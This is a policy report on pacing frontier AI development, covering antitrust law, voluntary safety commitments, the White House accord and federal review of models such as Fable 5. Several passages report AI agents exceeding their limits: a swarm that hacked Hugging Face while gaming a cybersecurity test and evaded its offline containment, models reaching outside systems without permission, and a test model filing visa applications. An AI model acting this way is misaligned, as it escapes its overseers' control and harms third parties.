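Anthropic's other promise concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that such a wait, if it applied throughout the period of fastest progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

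Amodei proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as Anthropic's own 14 days. The AI Futures Project thinks this would delay the same two milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. Amodei described the 14-day wait as an experiment, which may explain some of the gap. But a company in the payoff table would also accept a much longer wait if its rivals had to wait too. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares Anthropic's offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving towards a cliff in fog.

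### A limit that rivals could share

OpenAI has looked for a limit that several companies could adopt. In *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. To measure capability, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed comparing models by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the next fragment of a text (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). A perplexity of 2 means that the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice between two equally likely fragments. Companies would agree on a series of limits and would not cross one until they could understand and monitor their models' behaviour well enough.

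Perplexity is a single number that falls fairly smoothly as models improve, and researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, acknowledges these advantages on Anthropic's behalf but argues that perplexity makes a poor limit. It ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. Models learn much of what they can do during that stage. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss (the logarithm of perplexity), about 0.904. Yet Anthropic's internal capability index puts them at 127 and 142.5, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

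Kaplan also thinks perplexity is easy to game, and each company now measures it on its own private code, so the scores aren't comparable. The most serious worry is that a cap would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous because it can train a model to earn rewards in ways nobody intended.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would escape a cap. Among models with published weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as at the frontier (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. The effect would probably be smaller, because the data come from a time when nobody had a cap to work around.

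### What an agreement would need

A waiting period is easier to measure than perplexity because it mostly requires counting days, though someone still has to decide which models count as an advance. But it is harder to check, because nobody outside a company can see whether researchers are quietly using a new model before the period ends. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes embedding outside evaluators in each company, with roughly the access of an employee, much as some banks have government supervisors working alongside their staff. Anthropic committed to this in September and has since begun working with such evaluators.

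The evaluators could report a broken promise but not punish it. In the payoff table, a company gains $26.5 billion by cheating while its rival stays careful, and a week of bad press is unlikely to cost that much. Companies could write penalties into a contract, but a court won't enforce a contract that breaks antitrust law.

Limits on AI development also have to cover companies that never agreed to them, including some that don't exist yet. If companies A and B slow down, company C can take their customers and staff, and the more carefully A and B behave, the more C gains. A contract between A and B can't bind C, but a law can apply to every company that trains a sufficiently capable model. Even a national law leaves out foreign developers. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead, so it would probably need an agreement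 with China.

### When a safety pact looks like a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their good and bad effects, an approach called the rule of reason. They condemn a few kinds outright, such as agreements to limit output. Felstead explains that a joint pause might look exactly like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing on when not to release products.

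Even a court that weighed the effects might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In the 1970s an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good for people. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people outside any deal. But a company that wrongly counted on leniency could face years of lawsuits and have to pay three times the damage.

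The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on how companies arrange it. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk because there is no agreement, but there is also little to hold companies to the scheme. If each company instead signs a contract with a shared auditor, the arrangement is still risky but easier to defend than a direct pact. A formal pact with notification, checks and penalties would work best, but those features would also help a plaintiff prove a conspiracy.

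In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. They argue that paying subscribers lost out, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one. Public statements are weak evidence of a secret deal, but the suit gives company lawyers another reason for caution. Just Security reported that the lawyers already found the law too unclear to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies, even about security.

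The government has done little to reassure companies that want to work together on AI safety. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) have withdrawn their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They opened an inquiry into what should replace them, which took comments until April (DLA Piper, 2026). In response, CEI, a free-market think tank, asked for a safe harbour for work on AI safety, a defined set of activities that the agencies promise not to challenge.

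Companies have also asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration accused them of trying to keep competitors out, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both an exemption and new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). From the other side of politics, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

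It is reasonable to suspect a pact among today's leading AI companies, because it could protect them from cheaper models as well as protect the public from dangerous ones. When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts about this in November, almost none wanted Congress to write a special exemption. Several preferred a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. That could help with joint safety research, but it wouldn't stop consumers or state governments from suing over a pause.

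Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at specified capability thresholds. Companies that obey a law aren't conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem disappears.

### Where goodwill works

Amodei has a serious reply to this, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is not a neutral witness, and Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's safety work mainly to get the job. But a few hundred researchers can be very hard to replace, so their opinions plausibly count for more than those of ordinary employees elsewhere. In July more than 1,200 workers at leading developers, including some senior executives, asked the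 US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Rivals sometimes copy each other's openness. Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity figures on 22 November, knowing they would show competitors where the company stood, and Kaplan published Anthropic's 12 days later. This openness could be dangerous, because in Armstrong and colleagues' model, companies may take more risks when they can see how close the race is. But without shared figures, nobody could agree on a limit or check that others were keeping to it.

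Investors don't always punish restraint. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the November announcement. Investors may have thought the delay was good for the company, or too short to matter.

Voluntary steps can also show legislators what is practical. If Anthropic's staff can work for 14 days without their newest model for research, other companies will find it harder to argue that a waiting period is impossible. Anthropic may also discover loopholes before anyone writes them into a law. DNA suppliers began screening orders voluntarily long before the government made it a condition of federal funding.

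Goodwill works best where a precaution is cheap or also benefits the company that takes it. Better security against the theft of model weights protects the public, but it also protects the company's most valuable asset. If an agent deletes a customer's emails, its developer loses sales, so the developer will try to fix the problem without any law. A company can also bear a brief pause after a scare. OpenAI paused its own training after a swarm of its agents, trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

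A company's goodwill is much less reliable when a precaution costs billions, protects mainly strangers and lasts long enough for a rival to catch up. Pachocki seems to see voluntary restraint as a stopgap. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common "until shared safety bars are established".

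## Have companies kept their voluntary safety promises?

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made the first big set of AI safety promises, eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These too were meant to last only until regulations covering the same issues came into force. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

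The companies agreed to attack their own models in search of dangerous abilities and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They promised to protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and mark AI-generated images and audio so that people could recognise them. They also agreed to disclose their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

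Nobody set up a way to check whether companies kept these commitments, so academics later checked for themselves. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They searched each company's own publications, up to the end of 2024, for evidence that the answer was yes. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

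| Company | Questions met, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 |
| Anthropic | 24 |
| Google | 23 |
| Microsoft | 22 |
| Amazon, Meta | 20 each |
| IBM | 16 |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 15 each |
| Cohere | 13 |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 11 each |
| Apple | 4 |

The companies scored 53% on average. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps them advertise. They averaged only 17% on protecting model weights, which costs money and wins few customers. Eleven companies scored zero, and only Anthropic mentioned a programme for catching insiders who might steal the weights. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-made pictures and sound, but half the companies made no such models and mostly passed automatically.

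A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence that the company kept its promise. A company may guard its model weights well without saying how, since the details could help a thief, and most of the commitments did not include a promise to publish anything. Some scores were generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child abuse material there.

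The study also can't show whether the promises changed anything, because it has no scores from before July 2023. The six top scorers were all among the first seven companies to sign. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, these companies would have done much of what they promised without signing.

### Seoul and the safety frameworks

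Companies made stricter promises around the Seoul summit of May 2024. Twenty eventually agreed to name the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and to explain what they would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company was to set this out in a published safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025.

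Publishing a safety framework is about the easiest promise a company can keep, and anyone can check whether it has done so. Yet by November 2025, eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). They suffered no obvious consequences.

Companies that did publish frameworks could still argue about what they had promised. In March 2025, Google let the public use its Gemini 2.5 Pro model about three weeks before publishing the first safety document on it. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping them. It had called the March release experimental, and nobody had settled whether an experimental version open to the public counted as a release.

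In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, scored the commitments in twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. The criteria were partly drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, but the researchers thought this might be natural in such a young field. They were more troubled by vague wording, which made it hard to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its commitments.

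*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes how banks and technology companies already address this problem by turning each promise into specific controls. A company that promises to "restrict access to model weights" could list the staff who have access, review the list every month and log every copy. An outside reviewer could check the list and the log fairly quickly. Without such controls, two honest reviewers might disagree about whether access was restricted enough.

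### Grades for nine companies

The most recent broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June. Five companies also answered a survey.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
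| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F |

The highest grade any company received for preparing for AI that could match or exceed human abilities was D+. The experts also found it often unclear who could stop a release. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisory group, and xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to the decision to release a model. Z.ai and Mistral, which both signed the Seoul commitments, still had no full safety framework.

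The grades measure how good a company's practices are, so a company that promises little and keeps its promises will still fail. The panel had to assume that official reports were true, and it could not assess how well companies protect their model weights because companies rarely publish that information. The institute isn't neutral, since it campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and one of its 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed such a ban. Panel members decided how much each indicator counted, so that one may have counted for very little, but the exact grades still deserve less trust than the detailed findings behind them.

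The panel's most serious finding about promises was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. One reviewer complained of a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

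### Promises that companies rewrote

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it relax its own requirements if another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that the danger to the world would already have risen, so its own safeguards would prevent less harm. To use the clause, OpenAI must first confirm that the situation has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it adds no meaningful risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival.

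The last condition would still let OpenAI weaken its safeguards considerably. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filters stop 40%. OpenAI could then stop only 50% and still be the more protective company. If every developer had such a clause, they could all lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful one. OpenAI's reasoning is still partly right, because a criminal who can use the rival's model has little need for OpenAI's.

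Anthropic made a bigger change to its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the original, from September 2023, it promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it replaced that policy with a third version, which separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It moved some of the strictest safeguards into the second group. Anthropic would still delay its work if it believed both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

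Anthropic said that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan told TIME that stopping its model training wouldn't have helped anyone. In exchange, the company added new duties, including regular public reports on the risks of its models and outside review of some of them.

Strictly speaking, neither company broke its earlier promise, because each openly changed the text before the promise required it to stop. But a pledge to pause is useful only if the company keeps it when pausing would hurt its business, and both companies gave a rival's behaviour as the reason for loosening theirs. Anyone could have foreseen in 2023 that rivals might not pause. If a company can later cite that as a reason to change its promise, outsiders should not have relied much on the promise.

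Several companies now say they would support a joint slowdown. The Future of Life Institute notes that these offers depend on other well-resourced companies, including Chinese ones, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. No company has committed to pausing first, and the offers don't specify what would start or end the pause. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once banned military uses of their models, but they gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

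### Promises kept at a cost

Anthropic kept a promise not to let its models be used for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. When the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use, Anthropic refused and lost its contract, worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

This is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up money for a stated principle, but the principle was narrow. After an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's model, but maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines, because a person had made the final decision.

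Anthropic's framework also affected a product launch in May 2025. The company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help novices make biological weapons, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards its policy required. These included filters that check requests and answers for dangerous material. An early version of such filters had increased the computing power needed to run a model by about 24%. The cost was substantial, but Anthropic could still sell the model, so this promise was far easier to keep than a pledge to stop.

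On 28 September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Altman said the next day that the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". Like Anthropic's six-week training delay, the halt suggests that a company can hold back without a strict pledge to do so. But OpenAI made the decision a day before a White House meeting on AI safety, while rogue AI agents were in the news, so it is unclear how much the company's own framework influenced it.

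### The White House accord of September 2026

That meeting produced the newest set of promises. On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the term Trump now prefers for AI). The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX.

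Zuckerberg came up with the idea for the accord and circulated the draft, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Both companies had signed the 2023 commitments, and both sell much of the computing power that other AI companies use. No Chinese or European developer signed the accord.

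Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord's four steps:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
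3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The leading developers were already doing much of this. Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that they already had controls of the kind in the first step, and that these didn't always work. The OpenAI model behind the break-in at Hugging Face got around a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached outside systems without permission. A company can therefore keep its promise to have controls and still have the accident they were supposed to prevent.

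The external auditor is the most useful addition, because the 2023 commitments included no way to check compliance. But the auditor works for the company and reports to its board, and none of the four steps requires the company to publish the findings. Financial audits are similar in form but are backed by law. Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, American executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. The accord also lacks the firmest part of the Seoul commitments, since none of its steps specifies when a company should stop.

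Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies understood that they had to "self-police". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) quotes him comparing it to a constitution. The accord contains no penalties, but the signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced innovation with regulation. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing, and pointed to the recent hacking incidents.

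### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to work out what the federal government should do about AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. One of the vice-chairs is Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman who had been suspicious of the companies' request for an antitrust exemption. Other members include the vice-president and the defence and Treasury secretaries (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

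*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force first acted after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 15 October the group adopted a charter that gives it until about 12 February 2027 to settle the government's approach. Clayton helps run a working group on the accord, and Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is building a system through which companies will report hacks and other incidents. The members discussed no new laws or rules at the 15 October meeting.

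The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the task force and the six companies agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Task for each company | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a dated plan for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
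| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

The White House says the companies "will aim" to meet these dates. They have no deadline for finishing an audit or putting all the controls into practice. The controls should cover "critical areas", but Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that nobody has defined these. Still, the dates are an improvement on the 2023 commitments, because by February anyone will be able to ask each company which auditor it hired and whether its board committee met.

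### The chemical industry's experience

Chemical companies tried self-regulation after gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984. Trust in the industry collapsed, and at the end of the 1980s the main American trade association required its members to join Responsible Care, a programme of codes on pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. For years the association required no outside checks and did not expel members that ignored the codes.

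In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether members of Responsible Care cleaned up faster than other companies. They studied more than 3,000 American plants from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions figures that factories must report to the federal government. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals, and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for a plant of its size in the same line of business.

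Chemical companies that polluted more for their size were more likely to join Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary environmental and safety programme. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties. A company that did very little could still tell the public that it was a member, and its neighbours could not easily tell it apart from members that took the programme's codes seriously.

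In later work, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger also found that the programme failed to cut pollution. Members' plants released about 16% more, adjusted for toxicity, than comparable non-members' plants. But they estimated that membership cut accidents by roughly two-thirds. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and may kill its workers, while pollution mostly harms other people. The codes carried no penalties, but they seem to have worked where companies had their own reasons to follow them.

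AI companies have much stronger reasons to stop their agents from deleting customers' files than to prevent a pandemic that somebody starts with a model's help. Self-regulation also looks less promising for AI than for the chemical industry, because the risk from a model is harder to measure than a factory's emissions. King and Lenox could catch chemical companies falling short only because a law required every plant to report its emissions.

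### Which promises changed conduct

Companies have most often kept promises that required a specific action and still let them sell the product, such as adding filters before a release. They have been worst at keeping promises that they could break without anyone seeing, such as protecting model weights, and promises that would have stopped their work. Eight companies failed to publish a promised framework even though anyone could see that they hadn't, so making a promise easy to check isn't enough by itself. The nuclear industry's peer inspections worked better because a regulator and an insurer could punish a plant that ignored them.

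Whether a promise lasts also depends on who can change it. OpenAI and Anthropic could each rewrite their frameworks whenever they liked, and did so when the old terms seemed too burdensome. Anthropic's limits on military use lasted longer under pressure, perhaps because the company had stated them plainly and the dispute was public, so its staff and customers would have noticed if it gave way. That is only one case, and Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause in the same year.

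By this standard, the accord's companies will probably hire their auditors on time, because that is cheap and visible, but the audits themselves may be weak. A company could hire a small firm on 31 December, show it a few documents and no unreleased models, and still meet the deadline.

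## Who can stop or delay a dangerous AI model today?

An auditor can tell a company's board that a model is dangerous, but someone with the power to stop or delay the model still has to act. The table covers the United States, where the leading developers have their headquarters.

| Actor | What it can stop | Legal basis | How fast | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's executives and board | Training, internal use and release of the company's own models | Ownership and company law | Hours | Published or stolen weights; rivals' models |
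| President and federal agencies | Foreigners' access to a model, chip exports, federal purchases | Export-control and procurement law; otherwise only requests | Hours to days | Published weights; foreign models; most use inside a company |
| Congress | Almost any stage, by passing a law | Its power to legislate | Usually months or years | Whatever happens before the law takes effect |
| States | Little directly, but some can fine developers | State laws, such as California's and New York's | Months, after a breach | A dangerous model whose developer has met its duties |
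| Courts | A company's conduct or a government order, if somebody sues | Injunctions and damages | Days in an emergency, otherwise months or years | Dangers that nobody brings to court |
| Chip makers | Supply of new chips | Choice of customers; export licences | Months before training suffers | Chips already sold; finished models |
| Cloud providers | Rented computing; sales through their platforms | Contracts with customers | Hours to days | Developers with their own data centres |
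| Investors and insurers | New money or insurance cover | Contracts and shareholder votes | Months | Companies with enough cash |

There is no well-known case of a chip maker, cloud provider, investor or insurer stopping a frontier model because it was dangerous, so their rows in the table describe what they could do. Insurers have less power over AI than over nuclear energy because federal law requires reactor owners to buy insurance but has no similar rule for AI developers.

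A developer's executives have the broadest power to stop or delay a model. They can stop a training run, switch a model off for their own staff or cancel a launch, as OpenAI did in September. Boards have less power in practice than on paper, because they need the cooperation of the people they supervise. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

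States have more power to penalize AI developers than to stop them from releasing a dangerous model. *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for legislators from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make large developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Developers that don't comply face civil penalties, but neither law gives the state a general power to block a release.

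### From Mythos to an executive order

Apart from the companies themselves, only the federal executive branch has taken a frontier model off the American market. Its involvement began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. A hospital can use such a model to find and fix flaws in its own systems, but a criminal can use it to find them first. The UK AISI's testers called Mythos "a step up over previous frontier models", according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). In an interview broadcast on 15 April, President Trump agreed that the government should have a kill switch or other safeguards for AI.

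An early draft of the resulting order gave the government 90 days to examine a new model. Trump rejected it because he feared it would hold back innovation. David Sacks, who had recently stepped down as White House AI adviser, also opposed it until officials cut the period to 30 days, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary review within 60 days. It works roughly like this:

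1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign electronic intelligence, leads an assessment of a model's hacking abilities using a classified benchmark. Its director decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as power companies can use the model early to strengthen their defences.

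The order also says that nothing in this part authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

A model is covered only if it is capable enough at hacking. A model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would need no review, although biological weapons are one of the main routes to catastrophe. The 30-day limit is also weaker than it seems. As Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out, the 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, and the order doesn't say how long the public must wait after that. A company couldn't sue to enforce the limit either, because the order creates no rights enforceable against the government.

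The order gives the government no power to stop a release, even if it is still worried after 30 days. Developers can also decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that voluntary participation could leave gaps, as could a short review or a narrow definition of covered models.

### Nineteen days without Fable

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive security work.

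Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it could have put pressure on the company directly. However, a warning to the government, reportedly from Amazon, led to the shutdown.

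On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even one who was in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Businesses that had built Fable into their own software lost it without warning.

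The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Sacks said the method made a cyber weapon usable, and that the government had acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic countered in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the danger and that the method revealed only minor, known flaws. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt almost all new frontier releases.

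Anthropic later tested other models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot and its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could write the same demonstration code. If that is right, the method gave attackers almost nothing new. But Anthropic's own product was at stake, and the government didn't publish its evidence. Rozenshtein (2026) noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. That is hard to explain if hacking ability was the only concern.

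Access came back in stages:

- On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos.
- On 30 June a further letter ended the requirement for both models.
- On 1 July Fable returned to users around the world, 19 days after Anthropic had switched it off.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier in the meantime, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests. It blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming work. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, to report serious ways around its safeguards quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

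A 99% success rate is weaker than it sounds if an attacker can keep trying. With 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

Anthropic would probably notice a customer who kept triggering the classifier, and it says that whatever gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

The episode also showed that there was no agreed way to judge such a flaw. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a method by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says Amazon's method would score very low on the first criterion. The government could still disagree, but the dispute would be about defined criteria.

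### OpenAI limits GPT-5.6

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its upcoming model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the government had not previously made such a request before a release.

OpenAI reluctantly agreed. On 26 June it gave the model to about 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI argued that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who defend computer systems, among others. But it saw a short delay as the best way to get the model to everyone soon.

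CAISSI, then called CAISI, ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the government had approved the launch, and the model was released to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. This restriction was much milder than the one on Fable, since nobody lost a product they were already using. It also gave the testers time to examine the model before millions of people had it.

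### A framework that nobody outside can read

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the review framework, and the White House said they had met the deadline. It refused to say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked for the framework to be published. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the largest companies had read it by then, but most open-source developers had not. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A company that shares its models with the UK AISI before release would need to know whether it still could.

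There are good reasons to keep parts of the review secret, since a published test would help a developer train a model to pass it, and details of what the NSA can detect might help an attacker. But the government has handled this problem before. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that export rules have long listed thresholds, such as the key length of encryption software, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. An AI developer could likewise learn which kinds of ability trigger a review without seeing the test questions.

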